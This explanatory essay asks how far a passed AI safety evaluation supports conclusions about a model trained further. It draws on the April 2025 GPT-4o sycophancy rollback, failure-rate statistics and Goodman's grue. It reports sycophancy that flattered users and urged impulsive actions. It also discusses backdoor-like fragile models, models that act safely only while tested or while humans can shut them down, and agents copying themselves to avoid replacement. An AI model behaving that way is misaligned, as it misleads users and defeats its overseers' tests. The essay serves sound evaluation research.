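# What passed safety evaluations show about AI models that can change abruptly with further training

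## The inference from a passed test to a later model

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer runs to find out whether an AI model has a dangerous ability or tendency. The model passes if its results stay within a limit the developer has set. Developers often keep training a model after it passes. They may adjust it several times a year, and each time someone has to decide how much the old result still applies to the new model. Some properties of neural networks, the kind of program behind modern chatbots, switch within a short stretch of training, so a test result can quickly go out of date. The decision would be fairly easy if models only changed a little at a time.

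### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Thursday 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and by the following Monday the company was rolling it back. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it told users what they wanted to hear. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the longer of OpenAI's two posts about the episode, describes how the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions as well as flattering people. The shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, puts ChatGPT's weekly audience at 500 million.

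OpenAI ran several kinds of checks on such updates. Offline evaluations used fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested for harm by malicious users, with further questions on subjects like suicide and health. In-house experts also talked to the model at length, which the company informally called a "vibe check". Then OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of ChatGPT users and looking at their ratings and usage. For the April version, the offline results generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like it.

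Some of the expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, though by OpenAI's account the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports three employees' account that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss this problem. If that is right, OpenAI had a specific warning before launch. It still had no measurement of sycophancy, because none of the tests it used to decide on a launch tracked it. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the experts' unease, and afterwards called that the wrong decision.

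The gap is odd in hindsight, because OpenAI's Model Spec, its statement of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also report that its competitor Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022.

### Training and checkpoints

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them. OpenAI starts from a base model that has already learned from a large amount of data, then trains it further in two stages. The first is supervised fine-tuning, in which OpenAI adjusts the weights to bring the model's answers closer to a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. The second is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and OpenAI adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

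The choice of reward signals affects how a trained model behaves. For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also made changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when the company assessed it alone. Its early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

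A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights at one point in training. Researchers often number checkpoints by optimizer steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), a study of how harmless-looking fine-tuning can damage safety, reports its main comparison at step 300 and extends some runs to step 1,000 to see whether the damage persists. A score from step 300 describes the weights at that step. Here, "further training" means any change to the weights after the tested checkpoint, whether through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or anything else.

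### Abilities and tendencies

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, distinguishes what a model can do from what it tends to do. Its example is a model that can write malicious code but does so only when directed to. Testing the model's coding skill would provide no evidence about that restraint, and little could be learned about the skill from a record of restraint.

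Testers therefore test for abilities and tendencies differently. To test for an ability, they do all they can to elicit it, giving the model tools, many attempts, and sometimes extra fine-tuning. One success is enough to show the ability, but failure is inconclusive because a better prompt might have worked. Grey and Segerie conclude that evaluations can confirm an ability but cannot definitively prove its absence. To test for a tendency, testers put the model in situations where it has a choice and record what it does by default. The result depends heavily on which situations they choose. OpenAI's launch tests did not cover sycophancy, which is a tendency.

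Grey and Segerie point out that a model may become more truthful because it has become more honest or merely because it knows more. A developer comparing the truthfulness scores of two checkpoints could easily mistake greater knowledge for greater honesty.

### Three predictions from one pass

People use a passed test to justify quite different claims about the future, and some of these claims need much more additional support than others.

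The most modest inference from a passed test is that the same weights will do about as well on new inputs of the same kind. If a model refuses 990 out of 1,000 harmful requests drawn at random from a large pool, it will probably refuse a similar share of the next thousand from that pool. Ordinary sampling theory covers this prediction. Practical problems can arise, such as scores that change with trivial differences in prompt formatting, but a tester can find these by running more tests of the same sort.

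The deployment prediction, that the same weights will behave well in actual use, is bolder because the conditions of use differ from the test in ways the developer may not foresee. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which a set of short test questions would not show. In July 2026 OpenAI described an internal model, designed to work on its own for very long periods, whose unwanted behaviour appeared in monitored use after the existing evaluations had missed it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of systems that help to improve themselves, notes that retained memory, tool policies and workflows can also alter behaviour while the weights stay the same, and recommends evaluating the exact configuration that will be deployed.

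Developers sometimes rely on the deployment prediction without running a new test. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company did not rerun its safety evaluations on gpt-5-thinking-pro, because that product is gpt-5-thinking in a setting that uses more parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI judged the existing results to be strong proxies. That judgement may well have been reasonable, but it depended on how much the setting matters, which the original tests could not show.

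*AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes a worse version of this difficulty and names it after King Lear, who learned what two of his daughters thought of him only after he had given them his kingdom. During testing, humans can still modify a system or shut it down. A capable enough system might behave well until they lose that control and differently afterwards, and nobody can cleanly test in advance how it would behave then.

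The successor prediction is that a model with different weights, produced by further training, will also be safe. It differs from the other two predictions because the model has changed since the test. The same essay contrasts AI with car safety, where a crash test gives a pretty good indication of what would happen in a real crash. That works partly because the manufacturer sells cars of the same design it tested. If it changed the frame after the test, customers would reasonably ask for another test, or at least for an engineer's explanation of why the change didn't matter.

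### The argument in four premises

A developer who relies on an old pass for a new model is making an argument, usually without writing it down. Written out, it goes like this:

1. The checkpoint passed its safety evaluation.
2. The pass is good evidence that the checkpoint is safe in the conditions of use.
3. A small enough amount of further training preserves the property that makes it safe.
4. The further training actually done was small enough.

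Therefore the later model is safe in the conditions of use.

A passed test is evidence about the later model rather than proof, and it can mislead even when everyone has done their job. The premises license a prediction if they give good enough reason for it at a stated level of confidence. The prediction must also be specific, and "The later model is safe" is too vague. A set of tests could support or fail to support a claim such as "The later model will comply with fewer than one in a hundred harmful requests of the tested kind, and we are 95% confident of this." How much confidence is enough depends on what happens if the prediction is wrong.

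Engineers in older safety-critical industries use a similar idea, the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. "Acceptably" and "in a given context" both limit the claim. A safety case written for one model in one setting can be sound and still give no support for deploying its successor.

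Test records can establish the first premise if they include the property, the limit and the exact checkpoint. The second premise must support both the prediction that the result will repeat and the prediction about deployment. The cases above show how it can be false even when the weights have not changed.

The third premise doesn't specify how much training is "small enough". Read loosely, it is true of every safe model, because zero training counts as a small enough amount and changes nothing. To be useful, the premise needs a figure with a unit. Training could be measured in steps, examples, computing power or the size of each adjustment, and these measures may disagree. For example, a single large adjustment may change a model more than a hundred tiny ones.

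Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that the developer generally cannot get the figure from the pass. They prove that two models can give the same answers to every question but respond differently to the same further training, with one staying safe and the other turning harmful after a single training step on innocuous data. So tests that look only at inputs and outputs cannot tell these models apart, however many questions the tester asks. They also trained language models that passed standard safety tests and then failed badly after one such step.

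Bakman and colleagues' result is weak evidence that a typical model will go wrong after a little more training. They built their fragile models on purpose, with a training objective that rewarded the hidden fault, and they do not claim that such extreme fragility commonly arises in normal training. The ordinary models they used for comparison stayed broadly stable after one small harmless update. The result gives much stronger support to the claim that a developer needs some reason other than the pass to accept the third premise, such as experience with similar models or knowledge of what is going on inside this one.

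Evidence from similar models is not very reassuring either. *SafeGene* (2026), which proposes a method for restoring safety after fine-tuning, compared models from five families before and after fine-tuning on four tasks. The fine-tuned models often complied with more harmful requests than the originals. The comparison covered whole fine-tuning runs rather than single steps, so some smaller amount of fine-tuning may still be harmless. But it suggests that developers should not assume an ordinary fine-tuning run is small enough to be harmless.

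To check the fourth premise, a developer needs a record of the training it did and a figure to compare it with. The developer has the record, but abrupt change makes the figure hard to state in advance. A little training does only a little damage when a property shifts gradually. But if the property switches at some point, the amount of training since the last test matters less than how close the checkpoint already was to that point, and a short run from a checkpoint close to it may be worse than a long run from one further back. The switch probability q, the chance that further training has moved the property into a different state since the last test, is therefore important.

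### Which premise failed for GPT-4o

The record does not support treating the April update as a safe model that further training made unsafe, so it gives no reason to blame the third or fourth premise, which are about further training. OpenAI tests many minor adjustments separately, combines them into one updated model and then evaluates that model for launch. By OpenAI's account, the version it released had been through that evaluation and was not trained further before release.

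The first premise was true of the tests OpenAI ran, but the second was false. Good results on mathematics, coding, general behaviour and malicious use were poor evidence about sycophancy, which none of those tests measured. One could instead blame the first premise, since the model never passed a test for sycophancy, but the practical lesson is the same because OpenAI treated the results it had as sufficient. The A/B test was poorly suited to fill this gap because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the same kind of rating had just become a reward signal in training. If users reward flattery, a model that has learned to flatter will do well on those ratings in both training and the A/B test.

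If we take the previous version, released in late March, as the checkpoint and the April changes as the further training, the other premises become relevant, but we can't judge them because OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy in March either. Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version, which OpenAI restored after the rollback, among the sycophantic ones, and they quote Sam Altman, the chief executive, complaining about "the last couple of" updates. Sycophancy may have jumped in April or built up over some time. The case does give one reason for caution about the fourth premise, since changes that each look harmless alone may not be harmless together.

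OpenAI has since started to measure sycophancy, which it had missed. In the GPT-5 System Card, the most recent GPT-4o scores 0.145 for sycophancy on a fixed set of messages and its successor, gpt-5-main, scores 0.052, a fall of about 64%. In early trials on real traffic, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. The two measures differ, but their rough agreement is the kind of evidence needed to support the second premise. The figures from real traffic probably deserve more weight, because OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward when it trained GPT-5, and that training was partly meant to produce low scores on similar tests. Neither of OpenAI's 2025 posts on the episode gives a comparable figure for the March or April version.

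## What a run of passes is worth in numbers

Suppose a developer runs 3,000 tests on a model, sees no failures and then doesn't change the weights. A model that fails an average of once in 10,000 uses would still pass all 3,000 tests about 74% of the time. Evaluations of about this size occur in practice. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini was tested for misgrading and never misgraded in 2,800 runs.

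### An unchanged model

Predicting how a model will behave in use from its test results requires assuming exchangeability. A series of results is exchangeable if reordering it does not change its probability, so a failure is as likely in the first place as in the last. If the developer's tests and the users' requests form one exchangeable series, the tests are in effect an early sample of the uses. The assumption fails if users ask for different things than testers do. It also fails if someone changes the model's weights partway through, because a result's place in the series then matters.

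Pierre-Simon Laplace used this kind of reasoning to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given that it has always risen so far. His answer is the rule of succession, which *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) describes in modern terms. The calculation starts with every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally probable, weights each rate by how well it predicts the results, and takes the average. After n tests with k failures, the average is (k + 1)/(n + 2). For 3,000 tests with no failures, it is 1/3,002, or about 0.03%.

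The 1 in the numerator comes from the starting assumption, since nobody has seen a failure. Other starting assumptions are equally reasonable. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed one that puts more weight on very low and very high failure rates, and it gives about 0.017%, half of Laplace's figure. So the estimate is reliable for little more than the order of magnitude.

A cautious developer will also want an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 3,000 passes in a row the limit is 0.1%, so a model with a higher failure rate would pass all 3,000 tests less than 5% of the time.

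The 0.1% limit on the failure rate still allows about 1,000 failures in a million uses, and Laplace's estimate gives about 333. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, and calls the result a first-order approximation because it treats uses as independent and ignores users who adapt to the model. Under Laplace's assumptions, the chance of no failures in a million uses is 3,001/1,003,001, or about 0.3%. Whether a thousand failures would be tolerable depends on whether they are a nuisance, like rude answers, or catastrophic, like usable instructions for a weapon.

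Engineers who assess safety-critical software face the same problem with starting assumptions. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) uses a collection of them and works out the lowest probability of future failure-free operation that any of them gives. An AI developer could do the same, though the resulting probability would usually be lower than Laplace's.

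### What makes a pass informative

These calculations assume that passing is evidence of safety. A run of passes supports a low failure rate only if the developer ran enough tests, the test inputs are representative of actual use, and an unsafe model would probably have failed.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) asks what a developer may conclude when a red team, a group that attacks a model to find its faults, finds none, and calculates how many tests are enough. The table gives the number of tests without a failure needed to keep the chance of wrongly passing a model below 5%. It also gives the chance that a model would get through AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful prompts, without a failure.

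| True failure rate | Clean tests needed | Chance of a clean run on 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 59.4% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 94.9% |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 99.5% |

Kaur uses these figures to argue against the view that safety benchmarks are close to worthless. If a dangerous model would fail 1% of the time, 520 clean results are strong evidence that a model isn't dangerous in that way, but they are almost no evidence about rare failures. Kaur also shows that if testing stops at 100,000 tests and the failure rate in question is below about 0.0014%, a clean run can't even double the odds that the model's rate is half that. Kaur admits that the mathematics is elementary and that the failure rates are assumptions, since developers publish few real ones. Any judgement about which row of the table applies to a given danger depends on those assumptions, though the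 table itself doesn't.

Comparing two models' failure rates takes more tests than setting an upper limit on one model's rate. Kaur calculates that a tester needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. A tester using AdvBench would detect it 22.6% of the time. A developer therefore can't learn much from a few hundred prompts about whether further training has halved or doubled a low failure rate.

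The count also assumes that the tests are independent, but test writers often produce many prompts from one template. If 3,000 tests come in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same family, the standard correction treats them as about 880 independent tests, which raises the upper limit from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur describes this correction as a rough guide, but more careful methods also raise the limit.

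Developers do not always publish what a reader would need to make such a correction. In Kaur's example, the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful answers on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers per prompt, but the card did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful. That number is the one that matters for deployment, because users receive individual answers. Sampling only one answer per prompt can also give wrong results. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that judging Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, by a single answer per prompt gave the wrong verdict on about 7.5% of prompts, compared with the majority verdict from 20 answers.

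The second condition is that test inputs represent use. Kaur points out that without some assumption linking the two, an unbroken run of passes puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures may all come from kinds of input that the tests rarely include. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries were ordinary use, and a set of harmful prompts ought to differ from ordinary use, so the gap is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it looks. Such a set might still resemble what real attackers send, but nobody has published a large enough collection of real attacks to check.

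Small differences in wording can greatly change how often a model gives a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite harmful requests in 25 ways, none of them intended as a trick. They estimated that Microsoft's Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes slightly less than once in a million tries. For the worst of the 25 rewrites, which meant much the same thing, they estimated 19%. A tester who used only the first wording would have recorded a pass and badly underestimated the risk from the second.

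The gap may be wider for agents, which are models that act through software tools. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that questionnaire answers are poor evidence about agents because the inputs, available actions, interaction with the surroundings and internal processing all differ. For example, a questionnaire might tell a model that its weights are about to be replaced and ask whether it would copy itself. An agent at work would have to infer this from emails, chat messages and files, and could then actually copy itself. They describe their case as preliminary, and how much agents' behavior differs from questionnaire answers remains an empirical question.

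The third condition is severity. Karl Popper held that scientists should subject their theories to severe tests. Here, a test is severe if the model would probably have failed it had the model been unsafe. OpenAI's tests before the April 2025 update were not severe tests of sycophancy, and another 3,000 mathematics questions would not have made them so.

A few severe tests can provide as much evidence as many weak ones. Kaur gives the example of a red-team campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. Surviving one such campaign raises the odds that a model is acceptable ninefold. If the unsafe model failed a fixed benchmark once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one half as often, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a failure to raise the odds as much. But a high success rate for the attackers does not by itself make a test severe.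 A campaign that breaks unsafe models 90% of the time and acceptable ones 85% of the time is hardly worth running, since surviving it raises the odds by only half.

To measure severity, a tester can run the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and see how often the procedure finds it. Without that rate, a reader can't tell whether a model passed because it is safe or because the test is weak. Kaur calls this check a positive control and says that laboratories routinely build the models it requires, but that almost none report the result.

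### Forecasting failures that the tests never showed

Some failures are too rare to appear in a practical number of tests but common enough to occur in use. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict these failures from tests that contain none. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same request may get 999 refusals and then a harmful answer. The researchers estimate the probability of the harmful answer for each test request. Two requests that both count as passes may have probabilities of one in 1,000 and one in a billion, and a pass/fail score doesn't record the difference.

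The forecast uses the ten most dangerous requests in the test set. Jones and colleagues convert each request's probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of requests that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives some reason to expect the points to lie close to a straight line. A developer who has tried only a few hundred requests can extend the line to forecast the worst request in 10,000 or 100,000.

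One test of this method used requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. In forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% fell within a factor of ten of the true risk. That is useful, though a factor of ten is a wide margin for a release decision. Across the main set of misuse experiments, the method underestimated the worst request's risk 34% of the time. It is also sensitive to which ten requests happen to rank highest.

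Jones and colleagues also assume exchangeability, here meaning that the test requests and later requests come from the same distribution. They forecast the effect of a larger number of requests and leave changes in what people ask to later work. Their largest simulated deployments were about 1,000 times the size of the test set. They expect the method to extend further but have not checked it on billions of requests.

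Another weakness was that, to save computing power, most of the experiments measured the probability of only one harmful sentence, although a model can give the same instructions in many different words. Angell and colleagues removed this limitation with importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version that often produced harmful answers. They then collected answers from this version and weighted each by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Their estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests also predicted the worst-case risk in the other 70% well.

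Their brute-force sampling also shows that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests a model will sometimes answer harmfully. When Llama 3.1 8B gave only its most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, it answered 1.6% of them harmfully. When it gave 10,000 answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests.

Most later methods try to make such estimates with less computation. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use no unsafe version of the model and instead spend more of their samples on partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using its estimates as inputs to the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. This work improves the estimate for one set of weights, which is not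 enough for a developer who continues training.

### When training continues

Now suppose the developer trains the model further after its 3,000 passes. With probability 1 − q, the property is still in its old state and the old estimate holds. With probability q, training has switched it to a state in which the model fails 20% of the time. The predicted failure rate is then

(1 − q) × 1/3,002 + q × 0.2

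where 1/3,002 is the 0.0003 or so from the rule of succession. The 20% is an arbitrary figure for a bad but not total failure of safety. The next table shows what each part of the sum contributes at a million uses.

| q | Expected failures from the old state | Expected failures from the switched state |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 333 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 333 | 200 |
| 0.17% | 333 | 340 |
| 1% | 330 | 2,000 |
| 10% | 300 | 20,000 |

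The two parts are equal when q is 5/3,007, or about 0.17%. Above that, most of the expected failures come from the possibility of a switch, which the 3,000 tests did not examine. Few developers could honestly claim to know that their q is below this level. If the switched state failed 2% of the time instead of 20%, the two parts would be equal at a q of about 1.6%, a limit that is easier to meet but still demanding.

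The totals are averages over two very different outcomes. When q is 1%, there is a 99% chance of about 333 failures and a 1% chance of about 200,000. The expected number of failures is therefore about 2,330, though no model in the example would produce close to that many.

An upper limit on the failure rate can hide this. Under Laplace's starting assumption, the developer can interpret the rule of three as a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 0.1%. Adding a 1% chance of a switch lowers that probability only to about 94%, but it increases the expected number of failures sevenfold. Someone who reported only the limit would hardly notice the difference. Once q, the chance of a switch, passes 5%, the 95% limit jumps from a fraction of a percent to 20%.

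If q is 1%, raising the number of passes on the old checkpoint from 3,000 to three million lowers the predicted failure rate only from about 0.23% to 0.20%. The first part of the sum almost disappears, but the second part stays at 0.2%. The extra passes don't change q, because they were equally probable whether or not the later training would switch the property. Martin and colleagues give the general rule: if two hypotheses both entail the evidence, their probabilities keep the same ratio after the evidence comes in. Popper called this "shattering" for the idea that favourable evidence can choose between theories. For a developer, it means only that evidence about q has to come from something other than tests of the old checkpoint.

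A developer could estimate q from its record of earlier training rounds. Suppose it has trained and retested a model 20 times and has never found a switch. If the next round is exchangeable with those 20, the rule of succession puts q at 1/22, or about 4.5%. To bring q down to 0.17%, the developer would need about 600 rounds without a switch. The rounds would also have to be alike, but developers change their data and reward signals from one round to the next. Perhaps a developer could pool records from many similar models, but it would then have to show that they are similar in ways that affect the chance of a switch.

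### Testing the new checkpoint

The other way to learn whether a switch has happened is to test the new model, and this may not take many tests. A switched model that fails 20% of the time has a 0.8^30, or about 0.12%, chance of passing 30 tests in a row. An unswitched model would pass all 30 about 99% of the time. If q was 1% before the tests, 30 passes cut it to about 0.001%, and nine are enough to bring it below the 0.17% crossing point. The 30 new tests improve the prediction far more than three million additional tests of the old checkpoint would.

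If the first new test fails, q rises from 1% to about 86%, because a failure is 600 times as likely in the switched state as in the old one. The developer should then stop and investigate, even though a single failure might look like bad luck.

The example is favourable because the switched state is easy to detect. Suppose instead that a switch introduces a new and much more serious kind of failure that occurs once in 10,000 uses. Thirty passes would leave q almost unchanged. By Kaur's figures, the developer would need about 30,000 clean tests to keep the chance of missing the switched state below 5%, and those tests would lower a q of 1% only to about 0.05%. The developer would need about 67,000 clean tests to lower q as much as 30 did in the easy case. A million uses of the switched model would produce about 100 of these failures.

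Importance sampling may reduce the amount of testing needed, but its estimates can be wrong if the unsafe version doesn't fail in the same ways as the real model. In one of the coding tasks that Reichherzer and colleagues studied, the version they had pushed towards failure did not write the faulty programs that the real model wrote. The reweighted estimates were less than 2% of the rate they found by direct counting. Without the direct count, a developer would have had no way of knowing that the estimates were too low.

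If the switched model can recognise the tests and behaves well during them, both states pass every test, and q stays at 1% however many new tests the model passes. If there is an even chance that a switched model can recognise the tests, new passes can rule out only the switched models that can't, so q never falls below about 0.5%. A positive control might not reveal the problem, because, as Kaur notes, the reference model may not hide its ability the way the tested model does.

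### Assuming that change is smooth

A developer might try to avoid q by assuming that the failure rate can't change quickly. The simplest version of this smoothness assumption sets a maximum change per unit of training. If the failure rate can rise by at most 0.01 percentage points in 100 steps, a model with an upper limit of 0.1% has a limit of 0.2% after another 1,000 steps. It would need at least 199,000 steps to go from 0.1% to 20%.

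This would be very useful because it would supply the figure and unit missing from the third premise of the argument from a passed test, which is that a small enough amount of training preserves safety. A developer who could tolerate a failure rate of 0.5% could train for 4,000 more steps before testing again. The old passes would also matter, since a lower limit on the starting failure rate would allow more training.

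But we can't infer the maximum from the passes, as the fragile models built by Bakman and colleagues showed. Tests at several checkpoints are better evidence, though they only measure the average change between checkpoints. The failure rate might stay flat for 900 steps and then rise in the last 100. Even a long record of gradual change supports the assumption only for training of the same kind.

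Failure rates can change quickly when training targets them. Reichherzer and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write more secure code, and counted failures at successive checkpoints. On one task, the failure rate fell from 2.9% at step 8 to 0.019% at step 10, about a 150-fold drop. A maximum rate of change would have to allow about 1.4 percentage points per step to cover this drop, and at that rate a model could go from 0.1% to 20% in 14 steps. Because the training was designed to produce this improvement, the result is weak evidence about how fast an unrelated property drifts. However, Reichherzer and colleagues also found that training towards insecure code shifted the model's output probabilities further than training towards secure code did at the same checkpoint.

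Their own method relies on a different smoothness assumption, which they tested. They take two checkpoints, from before and after safety training, and use the difference between the checkpoints' output probabilities to push the model back towards failure until failures are common. Then they measure the failure rate and extend a straight line, on a logarithmic scale, down to rates so low that counting failures directly would take a lot of sampling. Of 41 estimates, 37 came within a factor of three of the rates they found by direct counting. Two of the worst misses were about five times too high and eight times too low. The evidence covers short pieces of code from one model, and they warn that the line bends when failures become very common. The method also needs the output probabilities of both checkpoints, so a developer can't use it to predict the failure rate of a model it hasn't trained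 yet.

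## Why the same passes fit rival predictions

Anyone who assumes that a failure rate changes smoothly is assuming that further training will have the same kind of effect as past training. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, asked what could justify this kind of assumption. He argued that whenever we infer something from experience, we assume that the future will resemble the past. Logic alone cannot prove that it will, because there is no contradiction in a world where the sun fails to rise tomorrow. Experience cannot prove it either, because someone who argues that the future will resemble the past since it always has is already assuming that past patterns will continue.

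In *The Problems of Philosophy* (1912), Bertrand Russell describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. By Laplace's rule of succession, after 100 feedings the chicken should put the chance of another at 101/102, or about 99%. The chicken doesn't know why the man feeds it, so each feeding makes it more confident, and it is most confident on the morning it dies.

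Unlike the chicken, a developer can find out a good deal about its model and how the model is trained. It needs this information because a record of passes fits the prediction that the next model will be unsafe just as well as the prediction that it will be safe.

### Green and grue

Hume asked whether we may extend a past regularity into the future. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), asked which regularity to extend, since any set of observations fits many. He invented the word "grue" for anything that is either green and examined before some future time t, or blue and not examined before t. Every emerald examined so far is therefore both green and grue. But "all emeralds are green" predicts that an emerald first examined after t will be green, while "all emeralds are grue" predicts that it will be blue, without any emerald changing colour.

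Goodman called a description projectible if we are justified in extending it from observed cases to unobserved ones. It is hard to say why green seems projectible and grue does not. Goodman answered the usual objection, that the meaning of grue depends on a date, by adding a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with these two words would have to define green as "grue if examined before t, and bleen if not", and would think that green was the word that depended on a date.

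The same construction works for checkpoints. A checkpoint is "safe-until-t" if it is safe and comes at or before training step t, or is unsafe and comes later. Suppose a developer saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, runs perfect tests on each one up to step 1,000, and finds them all safe. All ten are then both safe and safe-until-1,000. The checkpoint at step 1,100 will be safe if the first pattern continues and unsafe if the second does. Retesting the first ten can't show which pattern will continue.

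Safe-until-t is less contrived than grue. The date someone examines an emerald doesn't affect its colour, but a checkpoint's step number records how much the developer has changed the weights, which determine the model's behaviour.

Every later step has a rival of this kind, and the switch probability q is the sum of the probabilities of all the rivals that switch between the last test and now. If each step had a one-in-a-million chance of switching the property, q after n steps would be 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n. It would be about 0.1% after 1,000 steps and would pass 0.17% after about 1,700. In the earlier example, 0.17% was the level at which a possible switch began to dominate the expected failures. But the developer can't infer a one-in-a-million chance from its ten passes. By the rule of three, 1,000 steps without a switch show only that the chance per step is probably below 0.3%, and at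 0.3% per step, a switch in the next 1,000 steps would be about 95% likely. Even that weak limit assumes that every step carries the same risk.

A rival description can depend on a condition other than a date or a step number. In *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) define "saferous" as safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise, where E holds throughout training and stops holding in use. E might be that conversations are short, or that humans can still switch the system off. A developer who trains a model on safe responses has also trained it on saferous ones, and nobody can tell from the training data which of the two the model has learned. They add that most jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into dropping its safeguards, work by finding such a condition and ending it. If so, people regularly discover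 new examples of E.

Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives a more everyday example. A high score on a set of legal questions fits both "good at legal reasoning" and "good at recognising patterns in questions from familiar sources". These descriptions predict different performance when a lawyer asks for a memo that depends on current law. Testing the model on more questions of the same kind may never show which description is right.

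### Why more data does not settle it

Ebtekar and colleagues trace this problem from Hume and Goodman to the No Free Lunch theorems in computer science, the simplest version of which can be shown by counting. Suppose there are 20 checkpoints, each either safe or unsafe, and the first 15 are safe. The last five can turn out in 2^5 = 32 ways, and the next checkpoint is safe in 16 of them. A forecaster who starts by giving every complete sequence the same probability will therefore put the chance that the next checkpoint is safe at 50%. In a longer run, the forecaster's estimate would still be 50% after 15,000 safe checkpoints.

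Laplace's rule gives 16/17, or about 94%, from the same 15 results. The two forecasts differ because of their starting assumptions. Laplace treats every failure rate as equally probable, which favours sequences that are nearly all safe or nearly all unsafe, whereas the other forecaster treats every sequence as equally probable. Most people would find Laplace's forecast more sensible, but the assumption behind it doesn't come from the results.

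If assumptions like Laplace's have worked well on a developer's earlier models, that doesn't justify relying on them for the next one. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies one level up. If each project is a single item in a longer sequence, the possible continuations of that sequence also divide evenly, so success on earlier projects favours no assumption about the next. This is an arithmetical version of Hume's point that using past success to justify learning from the past is circular. Since people and machines plainly do learn, Ebtekar and colleagues conclude that anyone who learns from data brought some preference to it, and that this preference must be defended separately.

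### Four ways to prefer "safe"

Goodman argued that we should project "green" rather than "grue" because "green" is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it successfully in many past predictions and "grue" in none. "Safe" has very little record as a description of neural networks in the middle of training. Its long record is with bridges, drugs and cars, and engineers don't usually keep altering a bridge after they have inspected it.

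Entrenchment can also favour a description that includes a switch. Someone who cooled water from 20°C to 1°C would find it liquid at every degree, and might project "water is liquid". People now project "water is liquid above 0°C and solid below it". This has much the same form as grue, with a temperature in place of the date. It is as well entrenched as any description in science, but became so only after people had seen ice. In a young field, the developer may have to make a prediction before the right description has become entrenched.

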